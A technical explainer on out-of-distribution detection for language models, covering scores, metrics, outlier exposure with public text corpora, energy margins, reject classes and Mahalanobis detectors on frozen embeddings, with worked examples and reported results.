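# Public text corpora as proxy outliers for out-of-distribution detection in language models

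## Out-of-distribution detection and why public text stands in for unknown outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A system that recognizes such an input can decline to answer, warn its user or hand the case to a person. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes even the largest models as limited by their training data and still liable to make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

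People who build a detector usually have plenty of familiar text but no samples of the unfamiliar text it will be used on. Many therefore use public text instead, such as Wikipedia or crawled web pages.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarization model called PEGASUS on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with short summaries. BBC articles are in-distribution for this model because they come from the same source as its training data. Text from any other source is out-of-distribution. They gave the model articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, stories from Reddit and transcripts of casual chats. For CNN articles, it commonly produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

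Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model. A CNN article is OOD for a summarizer trained on BBC articles, but not for one trained on CNN articles. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore say the application should define the distribution. In most classification tasks, they would count an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. In a high-risk field such as medical imaging, any departure from the training data may count. They also offer a looser definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which the model cannot, or should not, generalize. Under that definition, the owner of the BBC summarizer might well want it to accept CNN articles. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which deals with images, concludes that assembling an OOD test set always involves subjective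 choices.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a text as OOD when its probability under the in-distribution source falls below a chosen cutoff. If the BBC is the in-distribution source, a CNN report that could just as well have run there is in-distribution by this definition, although it counts as OOD when texts are classified by source. Test sets nearly always classify by source, so some of the errors they record are unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates the theoretical result behind this, that no detector can in general be free of error where the in-distribution and OOD distributions overlap.

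### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes an OOD score for each input, a number that is higher when the input looks more out-of-distribution. The threshold is the score above which the system flags the input. (Some papers, *AP-OOD* among them, reverse the sign, so that a high score means familiar text. Nothing else changes.)

For a classifier, the simplest score comes from the maximum softmax probability. The network produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the model's confidence in its answer, and its negative serves as the OOD score:

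OOD score(x) = −maxₖ p(y = k | x)

A summarizer has no classes of this kind. It picks one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and the natural counterpart is the perplexity of the summary y that it writes for the document x:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) )

where T is the number of tokens in the summary. If the model gave every token it wrote a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally good tokens at each step. High perplexity means hesitation, and the hope is that hesitation signals unfamiliar input.

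### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector scores 20 BBC articles and 20 chat logs, with these invented results:

| OOD score | BBC articles | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 18 |

The usual summary figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Pairing each log with each article in the table gives 400 pairs. The 18 logs at score 5 outrank every article, which accounts for 360 correctly ordered pairs. The log at score 2 outranks 14 articles, and the log at score 0 outranks none, so the AUROC is 374/400, or 93.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to score in-distribution inputs higher than outliers.

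AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold, so papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. The class treated as positive differs between papers.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers (their text experiments use 90%, hence FPR90). Catching 19 of the 20 chat logs in the table requires lowering the threshold to 1, at which six of the 20 articles (30%) raise a false alarm. Hofmann and colleagues instead set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution text passes, and measure the share of outliers that also pass. A threshold of 3 passes 19 of the 20 articles and two of the 20 logs (10%). The same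 detector on the same data therefore has an FPR95 of 30% or 10%, depending on whether the metric measures false alarms or missed outliers, so an FPR95 is of little use unless its convention is stated.

The choice also matters in practice, because an engineer can set the second threshold using only BBC articles, but needs a sample of outliers to set a threshold that catches 95% of them.

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outliers are. If the detector were run on 2,000 articles and 20 chat logs, with each group's scores in the same proportions as before, both would stay the same. But a threshold of 1 would now produce 600 false alarms and 19 correct ones, so precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, would fall from 76% to about 3%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on how common outliers are, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel reported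 it alongside AUROC. This also makes AUPR hard to compare across papers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier for every five in-distribution inputs, a mix in which random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%. AUPR also changes if in-distribution text is the positive class.

### Why models are confident on unfamiliar text

The softmax is part of the problem. Its probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the model cannot output "none of these", and the exponential magnifies small differences between the raw scores. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on outliers than on familiar inputs, so it can rank inputs even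 when its absolute value is misleading. For example, the confidence of a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews distinguished product reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 95%.

A deeper objection is that confidence doesn't measure whether an input belongs to the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty about that from uncertainty about which label is right. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane as a dog if it happens to share the features that separate the two. Most of their experiments use images, but one tests BART, a language model, after training on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI, the confidence-based scores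 also accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, two other datasets of sentence pairs. That is hardly better than flagging inputs at random. Confidence on SNLI may be partly justified, since it has the same task and the same three labels, but this reasoning doesn't apply to QNLI, which pairs questions with passages.

Perplexity has the same weakness. In Ren and colleagues' test, it separated BBC articles from Reddit stories with an AUROC of 0.909, but scored only 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the summarizer's perplexity tended to be lower on these unfamiliar publishers than on the BBC. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison and got 41.65%. They attribute this to news articles having many acceptable summaries, which makes a model spread its probability over them even when the article resembles its training data.

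In translation, where the source sentence limits freedom of wording, Hofmann and colleagues found perplexity competitive, with an AUROC of about 0.91 for both information technology texts and film subtitles. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.343 and 0.359 for the same two domains. The two teams trained the same type of model on the same corpus, though for very different lengths of time, and limited freedom of wording cannot explain both results. Perplexity is perhaps unreliable rather than uniformly bad.

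### Near and far, topic and style

The CNN and Reddit figures differ so much because CNN articles are more similar to BBC articles than Reddit posts are. Ren and colleagues call news from other publishers near outliers, because it closely resembles the in-distribution text, and they call forum posts and chats far outliers. An analysis of shared word sequences supported this grouping. Hendrycks and Gimpel had seen the same effect with a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal. Using the tagger's confidence to detect outliers gave an AUROC of 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper prose.

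Papers on images often use "near" and "far" differently. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) defines near outliers as unseen classes from the same domain and far outliers as those from another domain. In that sense, a CNN article would be a far outlier, and a result about "near OOD" images does not automatically apply to text.

The kind of shift matters as well as its size. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from background shift, in which the style or source changes but the classes stay the same. A flight-booking assistant faces a semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers. A sentiment classifier faces a background shift when it moves from film reviews to book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise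 but "book" replaces "movie".

This distinction can be used to predict which score will work. Suppose background features, such as "movie", are independent of the label and of the semantic features. Their probability is then the same factor for every label, and it cancels when the classifier computes p(y | x). A change of background therefore does not affect an ideal classifier's confidence. A language model that estimates the probability of the whole input is sensitive to both kinds of feature, but a small semantic change may be hard to detect from that probability when the input has many background details.

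Tests on English datasets largely supported this. Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with a fine-tuned GPT-2's perplexity on the input. When five categories of news were in-distribution and 36 others were not, confidence detected the outliers better, with an AUROC of 78.9% against 60.2%. When short film reviews were in-distribution and Yelp reviews of businesses were not, perplexity did better, with 98.7% against 57.5%. Confidence did better on one of the twelve background pairs. Perplexity's success here is consistent with its failure in the summarizer, because GPT-2 scored the incoming text, while the summarizer scored its own output.

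The Yelp case also raises a doubt about the goal. The classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on the film reviews it came from (93.8%). *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports the same pattern and suggests that Yelp's longer reviews contain more cues. Flagging those reviews would correctly identify them as coming from a different source, but it would not be useful. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on semantic shift and leaves changes of style mainly to robustness research. The summarizer does not fit this division neatly. It has no classes, its CNN articles differ from the BBC's mostly in source and style, and chat logs differ in almost every way.

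### The missing outliers and the public substitute

Each score assumes that outliers will differ from familiar text in a particular way. Samples of the real outliers would show which assumption to make, but the builder doesn't have them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this lack to distinguish the field from classical outlier detection, where the analyst has the whole dataset, including the outliers. An OOD detector first encounters its outliers in deployment. Collecting them beforehand is hard. Lang and colleagues point out that language allows endless combinations, and that a small hand-picked sample may bias the detector toward the kinds of outliers its collectors thought of.

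Before 2018, some researchers tuned their detectors on samples from each source of outliers in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that a deployed system has no such samples. In December 2018 they proposed outlier exposure, a method that instead trains the model on a large, diverse public dataset kept entirely separate from the test outliers. They hoped that what the model learned from this dataset would carry over to other kinds of outliers.

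*Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, an image paper from August 2018, describes training with unlabeled outliers from other datasets, and Yang and colleagues' survey traces this approach to two concurrent works. Hendrycks and colleagues added the claim that real and diverse data is enough, without synthetic examples or careful selection of borderline cases, and they tested it on text as well as images.

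Text used in this way consists of proxy outliers; papers also speak of auxiliary or surrogate outliers. Four public sources recur:

- WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles that *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced for language modeling. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into sentences and used it for their text classifiers.
- Project Gutenberg is an online library of free books, mostly old enough to be out of copyright. It served the same team as an alternative to WikiText-2.
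- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is English web text. Its makers filtered the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains. It leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).
- ParaCrawl contains sentences from the web paired with their translations. Ren and colleagues used its English-French part for translation models, which work sentence by sentence.

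The most direct way to use proxy outliers is in training the model itself, where outlier exposure adds a loss that makes the model uncertain about them. A builder who cannot or does not want to retrain the language model can instead fit a separate detector on its embeddings, the vectors of numbers it uses to represent texts internally. Ren and colleagues did this for the summarizer with 10,000 documents from C4. They treated C4 more as a background distribution, a statistical picture of text in general, than as a collection of outliers, and tested whether a new document was closer to the BBC articles or to that background.

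Proxy outliers can also help with tuning, since even a detector that never trains on outliers has settings to choose. Hendrycks and colleagues used validation outliers, distinct from those in the final test, to help choose the weight of their added loss. Outliers are also useful for choosing a threshold. Developers can use BBC articles alone to set a threshold that 95% of BBC articles pass, but they need other text to estimate how many chat logs will also pass. Proxy outliers can provide that estimate, but its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the real outliers.

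## Training the model to be uncertain on proxy outliers

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues take a classifier already trained for its task and train it further on labeled in-distribution text and a public corpus at the same time. A Wikipedia sentence has no correct label in a sentiment task, for example, so its training target is the same probability for every class. The OOD score is still the negative of the maximum softmax probability.

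### The loss, term by term

The fine-tuning minimizes

loss = mean[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · mean[ H(U; p(· | x′)) ]

where the first mean runs over in-distribution texts x with labels y, and the second over proxy outliers x′. The first term is the ordinary task loss, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, which is the cross-entropy from the model's output to the uniform distribution U. With K classes, U gives each a probability of 1/K, and

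H(U; p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)

This quantity reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives all classes the same probability. It has no maximum, because the logarithm of a probability decreases without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss on a Wikipedia sentence is therefore high if the model gives even one class a probability very close to zero.

Suppose a classifier with three topics (sport, politics and science) is given a Wikipedia sentence about a railway station, and its logits (raw class scores) are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, so the classifier labels the sentence as sport with fairly high confidence. The loss is about 1.573, compared with a minimum of log 3, or about 1.099.

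In terms of the logits z, the loss is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ. Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1/K, so the gradient here is about (0.454, −0.227, −0.227). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit for sport and raises the other two. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, they would become 1.546, 0.227 and 0.227. The probability of sport would fall from 79% to 65%, and the loss would fall to 1.308.

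In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which all texts share. Suppose that a football report, correctly labeled as sport, also has logits of 2, 0 and 0. The gradient of its task loss is about (−0.213, 0.107, 0.107), so training on the report raises the logit for sport. The two loss terms now push the same weights in opposite directions, and both can fall only if the network learns to use a feature that differs between football reports and Wikipedia sentences. The loss doesn't specify which feature. The network could use a difference in vocabulary, but it could also use a quirk of punctuation left over from preparing the files, which is why cleaning the corpus matters.

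The loss trains the whole output toward uniformity, so the detector can use the whole output too. Hendrycks and colleagues tried −H(U; p) as the OOD score on several image classifiers. The FPR95 (the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers) fell from 14.0% to 7.5% for a classifier with 200 classes, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% for one with ten. With two classes, as in most sentiment analysis, the old and new scores rank inputs in the same order, so the change makes no difference.

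### The 2018 results on text classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on three English datasets. 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from online discussion groups on 20 topics. TREC has 5,952 questions, sorted into 50 types, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has film reviews labeled positive or negative. The classifiers were two-layer gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state with each word. The team trained them on the task alone for five epochs, or passes through the data, and then for two more with outlier exposure, using sentences from WikiText-2 as the outliers and λ = 1.

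The test outliers came from ten sources not used to train the classifiers: SNLI sentences, IMDB film reviews, image captions, the English side of a translation test set, Yelp reviews, and five parts of the English Web Treebank (answers from a question site, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs). The table gives averages over the ten sources. FPR90 is the share of in-distribution examples wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 90% of the real outliers.

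| In-distribution text | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

(An appendix prints 90.07% as the final AUROC for SST, but the ten results listed there average 89.27%, in line with the main table.)

AUROC rose for all 30 combinations of classifier and test source. Wikipedia sentences are not much like emails or restaurant reviews, so the classifiers must have learned more than how to recognize Wikipedia. The TREC results may overstate how well the method works, though, because all of TREC's in-distribution texts are questions, while few sentences from Wikipedia or the test sources are. A classifier that learned only this difference would do well.

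SST remained the hardest case. A two-class model's confidence cannot fall below 50%, and a mixed film review can bring it as close to 50% as a true outlier can. Two of the lowest results after exposure were for product reviews (85.6%) and IMDB (85.9%), which also consist of opinions, with IMDB's being about films as well.

The IMDB figure was 54.3% before exposure, barely better than chance. As with CNN articles and the BBC summarizer, the change helps only if the owner does not want the classifier to handle film reviews from other sources.

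These gains of 15 to 28 points over a GRU may not carry over to pretrained transformers such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before they see the task. Small recurrent networks trained on a few thousand examples left much room for improvement. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) cites later work showing that pretrained transformers are more robust to OOD text to begin with.

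### Models that predict the next token

A language model has no task classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues used the uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary as the target at each position of a proxy text:

added loss = λ · mean over positions t of H(U; p(· | x′₁ … x′ₜ₋₁))

The OOD score was bits per word (or per character), the base-2 logarithm of the model's perplexity on the input. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 words would score 13.3 bits on every word. Training raised the score of Wikipedia text toward that level, while the task loss kept the score of in-distribution text low.

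The in-distribution text was the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper articles, and the proxies again came from WikiText-2. After ordinary training, the models had five epochs of outlier exposure. They then scored sequences of 70 words or 150 characters from the five parts of the English Web Treebank. The models processed each sequence without the preceding text, because that context would have made the task much easier.

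For the word-level model, the average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%, and the FPR90 fell from 48.5% to about 1%. The character-level model improved less, from 77.5% to 86.3%, and its FPR90 only came down from 99.0% to 89.4%. (The results for the five sources average 82.9% rather than 89.4%, which is hardly more usable.)

A model can have an AUROC of 86% and such a poor FPR90 because FPR90 depends on the outliers that are hardest to catch. On weblogs, the character model reached an AUROC of 79.2% with an FPR90 of 100%, meaning that a detector set to catch 90% of weblog sequences would also have flagged every newspaper sequence. Most weblog sequences scored higher than most newspaper sequences, but roughly a tenth or more scored lower than nearly all newspaper sequences.

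Spelling may be one reason for the smaller gain, because it differs less between sources than words do. After "th", an "e" is likely in a newspaper, an encyclopedia or an email, so at many positions the uniform target on Wikipedia directly conflicts with the task loss.

The added loss also trains the language model to predict Wikipedia badly, a drawback that classifiers do not have in the same form. This does no harm if the model is only used to score newspaper text, but it would be a strange choice for a model that must also write or answer questions about the world.

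### Confidence control

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the uniform target but measure the distance to it differently, and add a term for in-distribution text:

loss = task loss + λ₁ (A − C)² + λ₂ Σₓ′ Σₖ | 1/K − p(k | x′) |

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on its training data and C is its mean confidence on in-distribution text. If the classifier labels 90% of its training texts correctly, the middle term pushes its mean confidence toward 90%. The term is meant to prevent overconfidence, but because the difference is squared, it also penalizes underconfidence. This helps keep the uncertainty learned on the proxies from spreading to in-distribution text. An untrained network has low accuracy, and tying its confidence to that accuracy would slow learning, so Papadopoulos and colleagues first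 train on the task alone, then fix A and fine-tune with all three terms.

The last term sums the absolute difference between each class probability and 1/K. For the railway sentence, it is 0.454 + 0.227 + 0.227, or about 0.907. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer this measure because it is a true mathematical distance and draws all probabilities evenly toward 1/K.

That holds for the probabilities, but training changes them through the softmax, which makes the effect less even. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the gradient on the top logit is about 0.0002 for the absolute difference and 0.667 for cross-entropy. The absolute difference therefore provides almost no correction when the classifier is nearly certain about a proxy outlier, which is the kind of error that outlier exposure is meant to remove.

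Despite this, detection improved in the reported tests. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same kind of GRU, the same three datasets and WikiText-2. Compared with plain outlier exposure, average AUROC rose from 97.7% to 99.2% on 20 Newsgroups and from 89.3% to 93.8% on SST. On TREC, it was already 99.3% and did not change noticeably. The FPR90 on SST fell from 27.3% to 17.9%.

The SST figures for product reviews and weblogs are identical on all three metrics, which suggests a copying error. Without weblogs, confidence control averages 94.4% and plain exposure averages 88.9%, so the advantage of confidence control does not depend on the weblog figures.

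### Energy margins

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 10 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and 0, so a score based on probabilities ignores how high the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps this information, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −2.24 for the first railway example (2, 0, 0) and −12.24 for logits of 12, 10 and 10. Higher energy means that the input looks more out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues connect this to probability density: they interpret inputs with higher energy as less likely to occur. Any trained classifier can supply the score without further training, but proxies can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

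loss = task loss + λ ( mean[ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² ] + mean[ max(0, m_out − E(x′))² ] )

The first penalty applies to in-distribution inputs with energy above the margin m_in, and the second to proxies with energy below the margin m_out. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best values were −23 and −5. At an energy of −15, an in-distribution photograph is 8 above its margin and adds 8² = 64 to the bracket, while a proxy is 10 below its margin and adds 10² = 100. Once every input is on the correct side of its margin, only the task loss remains.

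Energy training only requires that the evidence for all classes together be weak, not that the classifier be uncertain about the label. With m_out at −5, the railway sentence with an energy of −2.24 would incur no penalty, although the classifier is 79% confident that it is sport. Outlier exposure would still train the classifier to be less confident. Energy training therefore partly addresses the objection from Li and colleagues that confidence measures doubt about the label rather than about where the input came from.

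Liu and colleagues tested the method only on images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the method wrongly accepted 3.3% of outliers when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data, against 8.5% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it accepted 47.6% against 58.1%. Without one of the six test sets, photographs of house numbers, the average improvement on CIFAR-100 falls from 10.6 to 5.3 points. They also fine-tuned each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

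*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applies the same loss to networks that process source code, which is closer to language but not ordinary prose. The margins do not transfer between models because they are on the scale of the logits, which differs from model to model. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for them near the average energies that a model already gives to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

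A margin can also apply to confidence. After training with outlier exposure, models still gave some outliers higher confidence than in-distribution images. To address this, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a penalty to outlier exposure when confidence on in-distribution images does not exceed confidence on proxies by a large enough margin. Their tests, too, are on image classifiers.

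### What the training does to the original task

Outlier training is of little use if it makes the classifier much less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible. The detailed figures for all three losses come from experiments on images, and the table shows how often each classifier mislabeled ordinary test images.

| Source and training method | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
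|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: task loss only | 5.16% | 24.04% |
| Outlier exposure | 5.32% | 24.30% |
| Energy margins | 4.87% | 24.58% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues: task loss only | 5.35% | 24.27% |
| Absolute-difference term only | 7.28% | 28.71% |
| Full confidence control | 6.14% | 26.86% |

Outlier exposure and energy margins changed the error by about half a point or less. The absolute-difference term on its own raised it by 4.4 points on CIFAR-100, and adding the term for in-distribution confidence reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the remaining increase insignificant, but it would matter to many users.

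Accuracy is also easiest to maintain on ordinary test data. Li and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure, on images of the same classes under changed conditions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. It improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as proxies.

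The equivalent in text would be a sentiment classifier that becomes less accurate on reviews from another website. Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, since the correct label can still be the top prediction with a probability of 55%. But the image result is a reason to measure accuracy on shifted text as well as on the original test set.

Results also depend on when the proxies are introduced. Hendrycks and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave a classification error of 5.16% and an FPR95 of 34.9%, again counting false alarms. Fine-tuning with outlier exposure gave 5.27% and 9.5%. Training with proxies from the start gave the lowest rates, 4.26% and 6.2%.

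They nevertheless fine-tuned in most experiments, because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. Tamang and colleagues add that people more often want to add a detector to a deployed model than to train a new model for both the task and detection. For a pretrained language model, training from scratch would mean repeating the pretraining, so the realistic alternative is to introduce proxies as soon as the model starts to learn its task.

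### A reject class, and tests with BERT

Another way to use proxies is to add an extra class, K + 1, and label every proxy with it. The loss on a proxy is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p(K + 1 | x′), and the probability of the extra class can serve as the OOD score. If the extra class also has a logit of 0 for the railway sentence, the four probabilities are 0.711, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.096. The loss is 2.341, and its gradient with respect to the logits is about (0.711, 0.096, 0.096, −0.904). A training step lowers the logit for sport and raises the logit for the extra class, instead of spreading probability over politics and science.

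A reject class is simple to use because the model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and nobody has to set a threshold. The trade-off between false alarms and missed outliers instead depends on the training data, where a larger share of proxies will tend to make the model reject more. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that reject classes were less competitive than their standard method, but gave no figures.

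Zhan and colleagues tried a reject class with BERT on intent detection, the task of recognizing what a user of a dialogue system wants. Their proxies included about half a million sentences from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. They also made synthetic outliers by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different intents:

h_out = θ h₁ + (1 − θ) h₂

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. A point halfway between "transfer money" and "book a flight" should belong to neither intent, yet it lies close to both.

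One of the datasets Zhan and colleagues used was CLINC150, which has 150 intents and 1,200 queries that fit none of them. They trained on a random subset of the intents and treated both the remaining intents and the 1,200 queries as unknown in the test. The table shows the effect of each kind of outlier separately. Accuracy counts "unknown" as one of the classes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for unknown queries.

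| Outliers used in training | Accuracy, 25% of intents known | F1 unknown, 25% known | Accuracy, 75% of intents known | F1 unknown, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Public text only | 37.6% | 36.9% | 69.6% | 48.3% |
| Synthetic only | 82.0% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Both | 88.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

The first row is low because a model trained without outliers never learns to use the reject class. Public text helped, but far less than the synthetic outliers did. It also gave lower accuracy than the simplest alternative, a BERT classifier trained without outliers and with a threshold on its maximum softmax probability. That classifier reached 66.6% accuracy with a quarter of the intents known and 73.4% with three quarters.

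Part of this gap may come from the decision rule, since the reject class must score higher than every known class, while a threshold can be adjusted. The comparison therefore does not show that BERT learned nothing from the public sentences, or that training on them with the uniform target would have failed.

This is probably because the public sentences used in training were much easier to recognize as outliers than those in the test. A sentence from a restaurant review is very different from a request to a banking assistant, so BERT can separate the two without learning the boundaries of the known intents. Many of the test outliers were requests from the same dataset with intents that the model had not seen. Zhan and colleagues call public sentences "easy" outliers and the mixed embeddings "hard" ones. Public text was still useful as an addition, raising accuracy from 82.0% to 88.4% when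 a quarter of the intents were known.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, found real data much better than synthetic data. In their image experiment, training with pictures from a generative network gave an average AUROC of 89.6% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning the same classifier on real web images raised it to 97.2%. But apart from one closely related set of photographs, the test outliers in that experiment were artificial patterns or came from entirely different datasets. The two results are compatible if broad public data helps mainly with far outliers, and synthetic examples near the known classes help with near ones.

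Direct comparisons of a reject class with outlier exposure are harder to find for public text. *MIntRec2.0* (2024) compares the two for intent recognition from text, video and audio, including in models built on BERT. Compared with outlier exposure, the reject class lowered scores on known intents by roughly 10% and raised the F1 for out-of-scope utterances by only about two points. The training outliers were out-of-scope utterances from the same dataset, so the experiment compares the two losses without testing the value of a public corpus.

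A reject class can also be difficult to add to a classifier that has already been fine-tuned. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease photographs, reports that adding the class disrupted what the model had learned, so training had to restart from general pretrained weights. Outlier exposure could continue from the existing classifier because it leaves the set of outputs unchanged.

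*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which introduced CLINC150, found that models trained on more out-of-scope data tended to detect out-of-scope queries better, but that the data was expensive to produce.

Later work on intent detection has therefore looked for ways to get outliers closer to the known classes with less effort. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) again combines synthetic outliers with public text, and reintroduces a threshold to revise the classifier's decisions. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) replaces the public corpus with outliers made by masking words in in-distribution text, and tests this method on BERT and RoBERTa.

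## Fitting a separate detector on a frozen language model

Outlier exposure and its variants change the language model's weights, which can make it worse at generating text. Developers can instead freeze the weights and fit a small detector to the embeddings the model already computes. This leaves the model's output unchanged, and if the proxy outliers change, developers need to refit only the detector.

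The detector's builder needs access to the language model's embeddings, which a company that uses the model through an API may not have. *Trust The Typical* (2026) instead uses embeddings from a separate small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns each text into 1,024 numbers. This works alongside any language model, but the score contains no information about the model it is meant to protect.

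### Averaging, fitting and measuring distance

Ren and colleagues built such a detector for their BBC summarizer. The encoder, the part of PEGASUS that reads the document, produces one vector hᵢ for each of the document's L tokens. They took these vectors from the final layer and averaged them:

z = (1/L) Σᵢ hᵢ

*PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model, and each vector in its large version has 1,024 numbers. A document of any length thus becomes a single point in a 1,024-dimensional space.

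Ren and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the points for 10,000 BBC articles from XSum. It has a mean μ, which is the center of the cloud of points, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The OOD score of a new document is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the center:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In one dimension, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. In many dimensions, Σ⁻¹ scales each direction according to how much BBC articles vary along it, so a step of a given size away from the mean increases the distance more in directions where the articles vary little.

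The same procedure works on the summary. The decoder, which writes the summary, also produces a vector for each token, and Ren and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to the averaged vectors of the human-written summaries in XSum. But a score based on the input can save a lot of time, because it is available before the model writes anything. Hofmann and colleagues timed a batch of 32 documents of 512 tokens each. The encoder took 28 milliseconds, the Mahalanobis distance took half a millisecond, and writing the summaries took about 35 seconds.

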